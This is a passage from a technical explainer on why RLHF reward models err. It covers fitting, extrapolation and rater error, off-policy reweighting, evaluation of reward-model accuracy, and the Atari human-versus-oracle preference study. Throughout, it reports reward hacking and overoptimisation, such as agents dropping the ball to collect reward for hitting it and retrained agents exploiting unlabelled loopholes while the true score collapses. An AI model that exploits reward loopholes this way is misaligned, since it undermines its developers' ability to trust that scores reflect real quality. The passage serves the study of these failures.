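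To see what the gap measures, write the two scores as

r̂₁ = h + s + e₁ and r̂₂ = h + s + e₂

Here s is the error that both models make whichever half they were trained on, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors that depend on the half. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the rater target h and the shared error s, leaving e₁ − e₂. Training pushes the policy towards answers on which e₁ is high, but not towards answers on which e₂ is high, because the second model's data played no part in the training. The gap is therefore a fair estimate of how much the policy has gained from errors specific to the first model's half of the data.

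In the best-of-3 example, a second model with independent errors would give the chosen answer an average score of 0.56, which is its true average h. The first model's 0.71 is too high by the difference, 0.15. If the raters had all overvalued confident answers by 0.3, both models would learn this and score confident answers 0.3 higher, so the gap would still be 0.15.

This design cannot detect rater error, because the same people labelled both halves of the data. It also cannot detect fitting error that the two models share. Two models that are too small in the same way will use the same proxies for quality, and two models built on the same language model will share its tendencies. Bai's team also warns of "correlated robustness failures", in which both models wrongly give high scores to the same strange outputs. Close agreement early in training therefore does not show that either model was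 accurate.

The later gap may include extrapolation error as well as fitting error, because two models trained on different samples will tend to disagree most on answers where neither has much data. The design isolates error that depends on the sample, whether the answers are familiar or unfamiliar. It also overstates this error somewhat, because each model trains on half the data, while a developer would normally train one model on all of it. If the error follows the square-root rate, halving the data makes it about 41% larger.

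Comparing reward models of different sizes reveals part of the shared error, because a much larger model may not repeat the mistakes a smaller one makes due to its size. In a second set of runs, Bai and colleagues trained each policy against a reward model of its own size and scored it with a 52-billion-parameter model trained on the other half of the data. Policies trained against the smaller reward models eventually scored poorly. These results are hard to attribute to size alone, however, because 52-billion-parameter models had written nearly all the answers in the comparison data, and the small policies' answers were often unlike them.

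### Dividing uncertainty between the labels and the model

Another approach is to have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty and to divide this by source. Statisticians call randomness in the data aleatoric uncertainty and ignorance that more data would reduce epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, sets out the usual division. Suppose several models each predict a probability p that a rater will prefer answer A. Then

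variance of the label = variance of p between models + average of p(1 − p)

The first term on the right measures the models' uncertainty from limited data, and the second measures the randomness of the labels. If two models both predict 60%, the first term is zero and the second is 0.24. If one predicts 90% and the other 30%, the average prediction is still 60% and the total is still 0.24, but the first term is now 0.09. More comparisons should bring the two models' predictions closer together, but they won't make raters agree with each other.

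In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) built a system that estimates both label uncertainty and ignorance. It learns from ratings of separate attributes of an answer, such as helpfulness and coherence, and predicts a mean and a variance for each. It estimates label uncertainty by adding up the variances. To estimate ignorance, they trained three such models with different random seeds and took the largest difference between the models' scores.

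Lou and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on arithmetic prompts, which they treated as unfamiliar data because language models were known to be poor at arithmetic. As expected, the three models' scores differed more on these prompts than on ordinary ones. But the variance meant to represent label uncertainty also rose substantially. Arithmetic has definite answers, so raters have little reason to disagree about it more than about ordinary requests. A model that cannot tell right sums from wrong ones cannot predict the ratings well, so it predicts a wide spread. The higher variance may therefore come from a model that is too small or has learned too little arithmetic, rather than from noise in the labels. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sources are usually hard to distinguish.

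The estimates can still help identify less reliable scores, even without knowing where the uncertainty came from. On 2,000 held-out prompts, accuracy was higher among answers with low uncertainty, whichever measure the team used. Penalising uncertain answers during PPO training also produced a better policy than training on the unadjusted scores.

*RewardUQ* follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has one fixed score and only the rater's choice is random, so any uncertainty about the score comes from a lack of knowledge. Lou's team instead allows the score itself to be random. The "uncertainty" that two systems report for the same answer can therefore refer to different things.

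*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating ignorance, including groups of models and a Bayesian method that works on the final layer alone. For an answer with features z, the Bayesian method gives

uncertainty = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

H is the sum over the training comparisons of the same matrices that make up Σ in Zhu's bound, plus a small constant on the diagonal. The estimate is large in directions that the comparisons rarely covered, so it measures the unevenness in the bound. Like the bound, it is limited because it takes the features as given. If the features don't encode whether a sum is correct, the estimate can be the same for right and wrong sums.

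No method was consistently best in tests on RewardBench. The size of the underlying language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. The predicted probabilities were off by less than 0.1 on average, and the upper and lower limits by less than 0.01. The second figure is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a limit counts as wrong only if the observed frequency falls outside it, so very wide limits would have no error. The comparison did not include training policies, so it does not show how accurate the estimates remain when a policy is trained to get high scores.

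Mistakes that raters share do not show up in either part of the uncertainty. If 95% of raters make the same mistake, the label variance is only 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for an even split. Models trained on thousands of such comparisons will also agree with each other. Both parts of the uncertainty will be low because they describe how well the labels can be predicted. A developer who discards the most uncertain comparisons will therefore keep the ones with shared mistakes.

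## Error on outputs the training data did not cover

Training moves the policy towards answers that were rare or absent in the raters' comparisons. The reward model scores these answers using patterns it learned from other answers, and those patterns may not hold, even with unlimited correct labels.

Suppose raters prefer two-page answers to both one-page and three-page answers by 1.0 in log-odds. The comparisons pair a two-page answer with a one-page answer 95% of the time and with a three-page answer 5% of the time. The reward model can only add or subtract a fixed score for each page.

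Raters prefer the longer answer in 73% of the common comparisons and 27% of the rare ones, or 71% overall, so the best fit adds 0.89 to the score for each page. The reward model therefore scores three-page answers above two-page answers, although raters prefer the two-page ones. More labels in the same proportions would not change this.

Now suppose the policy learns to write longer answers, until 95% of the pairs it produces compare a two-page answer with a three-page one. The best fit for these pairs is −0.89 per page. A model that could represent a preferred length would fit both kinds of pair, and with unlimited labels the rare 5% would be enough to train it. The error therefore occurs only if the policy's answers change and the model is too simple to match the raters' preferences. Statisticians call this covariate shift with a misspecified model. The error counts as extrapolation error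 if the threshold for coverage excludes three-page answers, and as fitting error otherwise.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies the idea to RLHF. Write L(θ) for the average loss, on pairs from the current policy, of a reward model with parameters θ. Let θ° be the best parameters for pairs from the starting policy and θ* the best for pairs from the current one. By definition,

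L(θ°) ≥ L(θ*)

The two sides are equal before the policy moves. After it moves, ordinary training usually relies on the wrong parameters, so it may miss the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and reinforcement learning.

In a toy problem that demonstrates this, each action is a point on a plane and the true reward has many peaks. The reward model, a network with only four hidden units, ranked pairs of actions from the starting policy well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed. The true reward rose and then declined.

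### Reweighting the old comparisons

A developer can correct for the move without collecting new labels, by giving more weight to comparisons that the current policy would be likely to produce. For a prompt x and answers A and B, the weight is

w = [π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)] · [π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)]

Here π is the current policy and π₀ is the policy that wrote the answers in the comparisons. The raters' probability of preferring A to B does not appear, because it is the same whichever policy wrote the pair. In the page-length example, the comparisons between two-page and three-page answers get a weight of 19 and the others get 1/19. Refitting the reward model with these weights gives −0.89 per page, the best fit for the current policy.

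The refitted model is now wrong about short answers, since it scores one-page answers above two-page ones. Reweighting moves the error away from the policy's current outputs but does not remove it, so the policy has to stay close to those outputs until the next correction.

The full algorithm does this in rounds. It trains a reward model with equal weights and runs PPO for 100,000 samples. It then calculates the weights for the new policy, retrains the reward model on the same comparisons and continues PPO, with the KL penalty measured from the new policy instead of the original one. It also resets the optimiser and PPO's estimate of the expected reward. Retraining the reward model after every policy update would be ideal, but it would take far too much computation.

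The main difficulty is that a few comparisons can end up with nearly all the weight. Dividing the number of comparisons by their average squared weight gives a standard estimate of how many equally weighted comparisons would be as informative. In the example, 10,000 comparisons are only as informative as about 550 equally weighted ones.

For language models, the data loses much more of its value. The average squared weight is at least exp(2 · KL), where KL is the divergence of the current policy from the one that wrote the answers. For the final summariser in Stiennon's project, at 18 nats, this is e³⁶, so no possible dataset would be large enough. The policy could move no more than 2.3 nats if the data were to keep even 1% of its value. The paper's error bound has the same weakness, because it grows in proportion to the largest weight.

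The experimenters therefore flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. A comparison with e¹⁰⁰ times the weight of another before flattening has only about 1.1 times the weight afterwards. This solves the variance problem but removes most of the correction.

They tested the method with a gold reward model, so there was no rater error. The table shows the percentage of answers that the gold model scored above a reference answer, after ordinary reinforcement learning and after three rounds of the corrected method.

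| Task and starting model | Ordinary | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains are consistent, but the weights probably did not produce most of them. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, which is about two thirds of the full method's improvement.

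The other 4.2 points could come from the weights or from training a second reward model, which may not repeat the first one's accidental errors. None of these comparisons included a reward model retrained with equal weights. Results for the same method also varied between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points. When the experimenters tried powers from 0.001 to 0.03, the win rate ranged from 70% to 74% with no clear trend.

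The argument for why a fixed reward model goes wrong seems mathematically correct to me, but these experiments are weak evidence that reweighting solves the problem in language models.

The method also cannot help with answers unlike any in the comparison data. For example, if the policy began to write ten-page answers and the data contained only short ones, there would be no similar comparisons to reweight.

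### When one score per answer is too few

A reward model can depend on the policy that generated its training data, even if its network is large enough to learn any score. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) trace this to giving each answer a single number.

In one of their examples, three groups of raters together prefer B to A, A to C, and C to B, each by about two to one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so even with unlimited labels, the best fit depends on which pairs the raters see most often. If the policy nearly always writes A, almost every comparison between different answers includes A. The fitted scores are then about 0.69 for B, 0 for A and −0.69 for C, so B scores far above C although raters prefer C to B. If the policy nearly always writes B, the scores rank C first, B second and A last, although raters prefer A to C.

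The cycle also complicates the division of errors, because the rater target h is no longer unique and depends on how often the raters would see each pair. Separating r̂ − h from h − q therefore requires choosing those frequencies first.

Munos and colleagues propose a model that takes two answers together and predicts the probability that a rater prefers the first to the second. The best prediction for each pair is the share of raters who prefer the first answer, however often the pair appears in the data. The researchers then train the policy towards a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

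This independence from the data holds only in the ideal case. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a pairwise model with limited capacity or limited data may still depend on which answers it saw. In the page-length example, a pairwise model that used only the difference in length would make the same mistake as the reward model. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters perfectly, a sufficiently flexible reward model does not depend on which answers it saw either. The advantage of pairwise models therefore depends on how far real preferences depart from a single scale. The paper's summarisation experiments illustrate the training method and do not measure this.

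### Accuracy on the policy's own answers

The simplest test for extrapolation error is to check a reward model on answers from the policy it will train. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback. For some prompts, they replaced the dataset's answers, written by other language models, with pairs of answers from their own policy. A gold reward model labelled every pair, so the five models differed in coverage but not in label quality.

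| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The model trained without the policy's answers was 17.5 percentage points less accurate on them than on answers like those in its training data. Extrapolation error doesn't account for the whole gap, because two answers from one small policy are often similar in quality and hard to rank. Even the model trained solely on such pairs ranked only 66% of them correctly.

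Comparing different models on the same test removes most of this problem. On the policy's answers, the model without coverage did 7.3 points worse than the model with full coverage. On the UltraFeedback answers, the model trained only on the policy's answers did 13.2 points worse than the one trained only on UltraFeedback. Training on a mix of the two sources, with the policy's answers for half the prompts, recovered 5.3 of the 7.3 points and lost only 0.4 points on the UltraFeedback answers.

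These answers all came from the policy before reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures a mismatch that exists at the start of training. Such a mismatch is common when developers use a public dataset or someone else's reward model. The experiment does not measure how much accuracy falls as the policy changes during training, but Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback and low accuracy on the policy's answers tended to cause reward hacking later.

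### A judge that stayed calibrated

Extrapolation error does not always grow during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tracked a reward's errors through a whole run and found that the errors barely changed. Both work at FuturixAI, which built the judge they tested.

The judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters. It reads a mathematics problem and an answer, and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. The experimenters adjusted these probabilities with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, then froze the judge. They used its probabilities as the reward for training a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. The policy wrote 25,600 answers over 100 training steps. The experimenters checked each one against an answer key, but did not use the results in training.

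The judge's average probability stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. This gap is E[r̂ − q], the total in the three-part identity, and here the experimenters could observe it directly. They also sorted the answers into ten groups by predicted probability and found an average difference of 0.074 between predicted and actual accuracy. The difference was 0.141 for a judge that used the same language model but took its probabilities from next-word predictions in the usual way.

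The policy's accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems also rose, from 72.2% to 76.8%. A policy trained on the answer key reached 76.9%, and one trained with random rewards reached 72.8%.

Several features of the experiment made this result more likely. Mathematics problems have right answers, so there were no raters to mislead the judge. The judge was about fifteen times the size of the policy. It drew on general training instead of a limited set of human comparisons, so it is not a reward model in the usual sense. The run was also short, and the policy probably did not move far from its starting point, since its answers grew by about a quarter in length and its accuracy rose by less than 5 points. There was only one run for each reward.

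Calibration was worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed. The judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. The likely reason is that the judge's two fitted parameters partly reflect the share of right answers in the calibration data, which was 36%. On the full set of problems, about two thirds of which the policy solved at least half the time, the judge's probabilities were slightly too low. A change of prompts can thus worsen a reward's calibration even when a change in the policy does not. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

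A well-calibrated judge can also rank answers wrongly. The policy wrote eight answers to each problem, and when exactly one was right, the judge ranked that answer first 59% of the time. These mistakes affect the policy directly because this training method compares answers to the same problem.

### Why accuracy does not settle the harm

A hypothetical reward model ranks answers perfectly except that it puts a worthless 1% of them above everything else. It orders 98% of random pairs correctly, but best-of-100 returns a worthless answer 63% of the time. Another model puts the best tenth of answers on top in the correct order, but ranks the rest at random. It orders only 60% of random pairs correctly, yet best-of-100 almost always returns the best of the 100 answers.

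The damage also depends on how hard one optimises. With the 98% model, best-of-5 would return a worthless answer only 5% of the time. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model by how often it misranks pairs from the starting policy, and success by how often the chosen answer beats another answer from that policy. They prove more generally that, under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method of selecting from the same samples can be, up to constant factors. If n is too large, best-of-n can still pick overrated answers.

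Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the loss in quality from optimising against it. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared how much the gold model's score rose when they optimised against the other model with how much it rose when they optimised against the gold model itself.

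The rank correlation between accuracy and the result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy clearly helped predict the result, but models with similar accuracy could lead to very different losses. The correlations may be higher than they would be among ordinary reward models, because these ten differed only in their flipped labels.

Wen and colleagues found that, as n increased, the gold score hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every imperfect reward model with another, even at similar levels of accuracy. The regressional effect described earlier cannot explain this difference on its own. If it were the only effect, accuracy would determine the loss exactly, and an accuracy of 75%, for example, would always mean that half of any gain in score was real.

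Testing the reward models on the policy's own answers did not consistently improve the prediction. The correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose to 0.65 for PPO. All ten models had trained on the same answers and so had much the same gaps in coverage, which meant that a test for those gaps could not distinguish between them. This may explain the apparent conflict with the results of Razin's team. The quality of the answers in the test mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the better answer in each pair was among the best and the other was about average, which is the kind of choice a well-trained policy presents.

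Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the differences between scores. Policy-gradient methods, including PPO, change the policy in response to those differences, so the policy learns very slowly from a reward model that gives all likely answers nearly the same score. Razin's team made such a model by shrinking the gaps between gold scores without changing their order. It ranked every pair correctly, but the policy's true reward rose much more slowly than with less accurate models.

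Across the reward models in that experiment, the spread of scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts. Accuracy on the policy's answers had a correlation of −0.28 with the same gain, though the negative sign is partly due to the model with the artificially small gaps. The advantage of a wide spread can be temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and could fall.

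### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Some errors in a reward model do no damage, and a few speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, classify them by following how policy-gradient training changes the probability of each output. In the simplest case, where raising one output's probability does not make similar outputs more likely, the underlying number from which the policy calculates an output's probability (its logit) changes at the rate

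π(y) · [r̂(y) − average r̂]

An output's logit rises only if its score is above the average for the policy's current outputs, and it rises faster if the output is already common. Most of the classification follows from this formula.

| Error in the score | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn to produce it |
| A common bad output gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
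| A wrong score is below the starting average | Harmless, unless the output is the best one |
| A very rare output gets a wrong score | Harmless if training is short enough |
| A common, middling output scores too low | Helpful: the policy avoids getting stuck on it |

The last row is the least intuitive. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a decent answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and every other answer has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44. Training on the true reward raises the decent answer's logit 26 times as fast as the best answer's. Once the policy gives the decent answer almost every time, the best answer's reward is only 0.2 above average and the answer is too rare to gain much probability, so the policy nearly stops improving.

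If the reward model wrongly scores the decent answer at −1, only the best answer is above average and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start of training. But the error helps only if training lasts long enough to find that answer, and a developer who stops early might have done better with the decent one.

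A similar effect appeared in a real language model that had to satisfy two formatting rules at once. When one rule was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each rule sometimes led the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it satisfied both rules could teach it both.

The row about rare outputs is the important one for extrapolation error. Its theorem compares training on the true reward and on a reward that is wrong only for a rare set of outputs. The two policies stay close for a given training time if the set is rare enough at the start, but the theorem's limit on the set's initial probability shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. In the earlier three-answer example, the wrong score for answer C did almost no harm while C was rare but caused most of the damage later.

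The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a simplified policy, so Shang's team tested it by training four language models with 13 reward models each. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore a wrong ranking when the worse answer still scored below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help. Knowing which kinds of error are harmful in theory is evidently not yet enough to predict which reward model will train the best policy.

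A source's share of the error is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it does. In the example, scoring the decent answer at −1 instead of 0.8 contributes −0.54 to the average error at the start, and this large error helps. Suppose the reward model also gives a score of 1.5 to a bad answer that the policy initially produces 0.1% of the time. That contributes only 0.0025 to the average error, but the bad answer now has the highest score, and enough training could make it the policy's usual response.

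## The Atari study that compared human and simulated raters

Video games are convenient for studying the source of a reward model's errors because they keep their own score. Researchers can hide the score from the system during training, give it comparisons instead, and then check the result against the score. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) did this with nine Atari games and tried to work out why the system played some of them badly.

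The policy is an agent that sees the screen and chooses joystick moves. It began by imitating a few games recorded by an expert, then played for 50 million steps with rewards from a reward model. Throughout training, an annotator compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and could prefer one, call them equal or discard the pair. The experimenters fitted the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, treating a clip's score as the sum of the scores for each moment in it. The largest schedule used 6,800 comparisons.

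In most runs the annotator was a program, the "oracle", which read the hidden game score and preferred the clip that earned more points. In other runs, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning compared the clips. Agents trained on the contractors' labels played better than those trained on the oracle's only in Beamrider. They did about as well in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

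Ibarz and colleagues consider four reasons why an agent might score badly. If we treat the game score as true quality, these reasons map onto the three-part identity as follows.

| Reason for a low score | Error in the identity |
|---|---|
| The reward model does not fit its labels | Fitting error |
| The agent does not maximise the learned reward | None, since the reward model may be right |
| Some labels are wrong | Fitting error if the mistakes are random, rater error if annotators share them |
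| The annotator wants something other than the score | Rater error |

With oracle labels, only a poor fit or a weak agent should hurt performance. Contractors can also mislabel clips or want something different from what the oracle rewards, so the performance gap between contractor and oracle labels includes both rater error and some fitting error. The list doesn't include extrapolation error, which the team examined separately by training new agents on old reward models.

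### Whether the reward model fitted its labels

The team first compared the reward model's training loss with the lowest loss any model could reach, which is the average entropy of the labels. A label's entropy is zero for a definite preference and log 2, or 0.69, for a tie. If 30% of the labels are ties, for example, the lowest possible loss is 0.21.

The loss came close to the minimum in Beamrider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It exceeded the minimum by 50% to 100% in games such as Hero, Q\*bert and Seaquest, and was more than four times the minimum in Enduro, a racing game. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so the oracle often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because of a one-point difference in score. The reward model did not capture these differences, but it learned that crashes are bad, and the agent raced well.

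In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a loss near the minimum is weak evidence of a good fit, because points are rare and a large share of the comparisons are ties. A useless model that gives every clip the same score has a loss of 0.69 on every comparison. If 90% of the labels are ties, the minimum average loss is 0.62, and the useless model is only 11% above it.

Plots of learned reward against true reward are more informative. If the two differ only by a constant and a change of scale, the points lie on a straight line. With oracle labels, the points for most games were reasonably close to a line, especially when rewards were summed over 1,000 steps instead of 25. Ibarz and colleagues concluded that poor fit was not the problem. In Q\*bert, the reward model trained on contractors' labels could not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip, but this hardly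 mattered over 1,000 steps.

These plots show the reward models at their best. For the oracle, the team chose the most successful run in each game, from runs that had 1,000 extra comparisons in which a program preferred the expert's play to the agent's. The play in the plots also came from an agent that had trained alongside the reward model, so the labels covered that kind of play.

The Seaquest result is hard to reconcile with a good fit. An agent trained on the learned reward scored about 500, while one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score reached 12,400. The player commands a submarine that must surface for air, which the first agent never learned to do. One reason is that the comparisons did not show how much more bringing a full load of divers to the surface is worth than shooting a few enemies. The oracle gives the same label when it compares 10 points with 11 as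 when it compares 10 with 100. If a rescue is worth more than any amount of shooting that fits into a 1.7-second clip, even unlimited comparisons would not determine how much more.

Training on the true score also helps to identify a weak agent. It gave better results than the learned reward in seven of the nine games, including 310 points against 85 in Breakout and 106,000 against 35,000 in Hero, so the learning algorithm was capable of more in those games. In Pong, however, the agent scored 11 when trained on the true score and 19 when trained on the learned reward, and in Private Eye it scored 42,500 and 52,000. Since the true score is a correct reward, the lower results in these two games must come from the learning algorithm. The comparison favours the true score, because that agent received a reward at every step while the labels covered less than 1% of the other agent's play.

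### Wrong labels or different aims

Ibarz's team made the simulated rater mislabel clips at several fixed rates to separate the effect of carelessness from that of a difference in aims. They estimated the contractors' mistake rate at 5–10%. Mistakes at that rate made little difference in most games but did substantial harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes alone therefore do not explain why the contractors' labels worked badly in Breakout and Pong.

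The training method allowed for some labeling mistakes. It assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, so the loss replaced P, the reward model's predicted probability that the annotator prefers a clip, with 0.9P + 0.05. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so this is exactly the correction for a 5% label noise rate. Label errors might have done more harm to a reward model trained without it.

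Montezuma's Revenge is probably more sensitive because so few of its labels carry information. Suppose 90% of the 6,800 comparisons are ties and the other 680 have a true difference. An annotator who sees a difference in 5% of the ties adds 306 false preferences to those 680.

Ibarz and colleagues do not explain how they measured the contractors' mistakes. If they counted every disagreement with the game score, the 5–10% includes labels from contractors who saw the clip correctly but valued something else. The rate of random mistakes would then be lower, which strengthens the case that carelessness was not the main problem in Breakout and Pong. But random mislabelling cannot reproduce a misreading that contractors repeat every time they see the same kind of event, so this experiment offers no way to tell a shared mistake from a different aim.

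The plots show that in Pong and Breakout, the contractors' reward models had instead learned to reward hitting the ball more than scoring points, so the agent sometimes earned more reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. To encourage exploration, they also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this created what the team calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

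Ibarz and colleagues describe this as a difference between the score and the human's own reward function. But probably no one wants a Pong player to drop the ball in order to hit it again. The instructions may be partly responsible. The contractors were told to judge only what they could see in the clip, as in the earlier study *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). That study's guide lists hitting the ball among the good things to look for in Breakout, and calls a visible death "definitely bad". If Ibarz's contractors worked from the same guide, some of the preferences attributed to them came from the researchers. For Pong, the guide mentions only getting the ball past the opponent and keeping it from passing one's own paddle. But a 1.7-second clip often ends before a hit has led to a point, so a contractor may have had little to judge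 except the hits.

Another explanation is that the contractors did want points, but the reward model was fitted with a wrong assumption about how they chose between clips. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that people judge a clip partly by the player's situation at the end of it. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward, but most people would probably prefer its driving. Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a simple driving game on a grid. The usual model assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. A model that assumes they compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible play predicted their choices better and led to better policies.

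Returning the ball in Pong improves the player's prospects even if no point follows immediately, because it keeps the rally alive. A reward model fitted on the assumption that people add up the rewards within a clip will count that improvement as a reward for the hit, and the agent can then collect that reward repeatedly. If the contractors would still have preferred the higher-scoring of two whole games, their target for a whole game was right and the error is part of r̂ − h, not h − q.

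Raters' labels can also change while their aims stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people calculations of how good each clip was by a particular standard, or trained them to apply that standard. Both methods brought people's choices close to the standard, and rewording the question had a significant effect in some settings. A gap between human and oracle labels therefore does not by itself show that the humans valued something else.

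### Training a new agent on the old reward model

For the last test, Ibarz's team took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though its reward model was fully trained from the start, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games the agent overoptimised the learned reward, which rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

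The reward models apparently came from runs with oracle labels, since there was only one contractor run per game to choose from. If so, the labels had no rater error by construction, as in the later experiments with gold models. The same reward model had trained a good agent in its original run. Whenever that agent began to exploit a loophole, clips of the exploit soon appeared among the comparisons, and the oracle marked them down. The new agent found loopholes that had never appeared in the old agent's play, and no one labeled them.

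This points to extrapolation error, though probably not to that alone. Ibarz and colleagues note that the learned rewards were less accurate over short intervals, and that an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly too early or too late. Rewards can be mistimed even on play like that in the training data, and a new agent that exploits this is exploiting fitting error.

Christiano's team had seen a similar failure with simulated labels in Pong. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played very long rallies.

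McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, later studied the retraining test in simpler settings, again with simulated labels. In one setting, an agent earns reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The original agents rarely went outside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and single reward networks gave some of its locations spuriously high scores. Many new agents went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks lowered the spurious scores, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. This is a much clearer case of extrapolation error, because the experimenters could see where the wrong scores were.

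They also trained a simulated running robot and varied how long it practised between rounds of labelling, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With more practice, the original agents ran better, but new agents trained on the finished reward model ran worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons had come to show mostly good running and so gave new agents little guidance. They did not find this trend in their grid worlds, so it may depend on the task.

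Continued labelling matters, and the oracle's labels arrived more often than the contractors', which complicates the comparison between them. The oracle labelled new clips after every 100,000 steps of play, while the contractors' labels arrived about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. An agent trained on the contractors' labels therefore had about twelve times as long to exploit a loophole before anyone marked it down. Christiano's team had already suggested that uneven labelling by contractors left the data concentrated in narrow parts of the game. Some of the gap between the contractors and the oracle may therefore be extrapolation error, although the four-part list includes all of it under wrong labels and different aims.

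### How much weight the human results can bear

The team ran each oracle setting three times but had only one contractor run per game. Scores in Breakout vary widely between runs, depending on whether the agent learns to tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball behind them, so one poor run could be bad luck. The preference for hitting the ball is better supported, because it appears in the learned reward as well as in the final score.

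Larger comparisons of this kind remain uncommon. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports that most research on learning from preferences in robotics still uses an oracle because human labels cost too much. One exception is *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used five runs per task. Average performance over seven robot-control datasets was 78.6 with simulated labels and 75.5 with human ones. As in the Atari games, the loss on one task was much larger than the average loss, with performance on a walking task falling from 108.1 to 90.8.

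The Atari reward model was a convolutional network with well under a million parameters, and it had to learn to interpret the screen from a few thousand comparisons. A reward model built on a large language model starts with far more relevant knowledge, so fitting error could make up quite a different share of its total error.

The game score is also a questionable standard for judging the contractors. Penalising deaths in Montezuma's Revenge is a rater error if the designers want points, but if they want play that a person would call skilful, the contractors may have been right and the score may be the wrong measure. A passive agent fails by either standard. Most short clips of that game contain no points, so deaths were probably among the few events the contractors could react to, and the reward model learned which behaviour to penalise but not which to reward.

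## Language-model experiments that remove one source of error

Chatbot answers have no game score to check them against, so researchers have studied why quality falls during language-model training by changing one part of the process at a time and seeing whether quality still falls. For example, they have made the raters consistent or dropped the reward model.

### Consistent and inconsistent raters in AlpacaFarm

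In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator that replaces human raters with language models, at about a fiftieth of the cost of crowdworkers. They wanted training in the simulator to go wrong in the same ways as training on human labels, so they ran both and compared the results.

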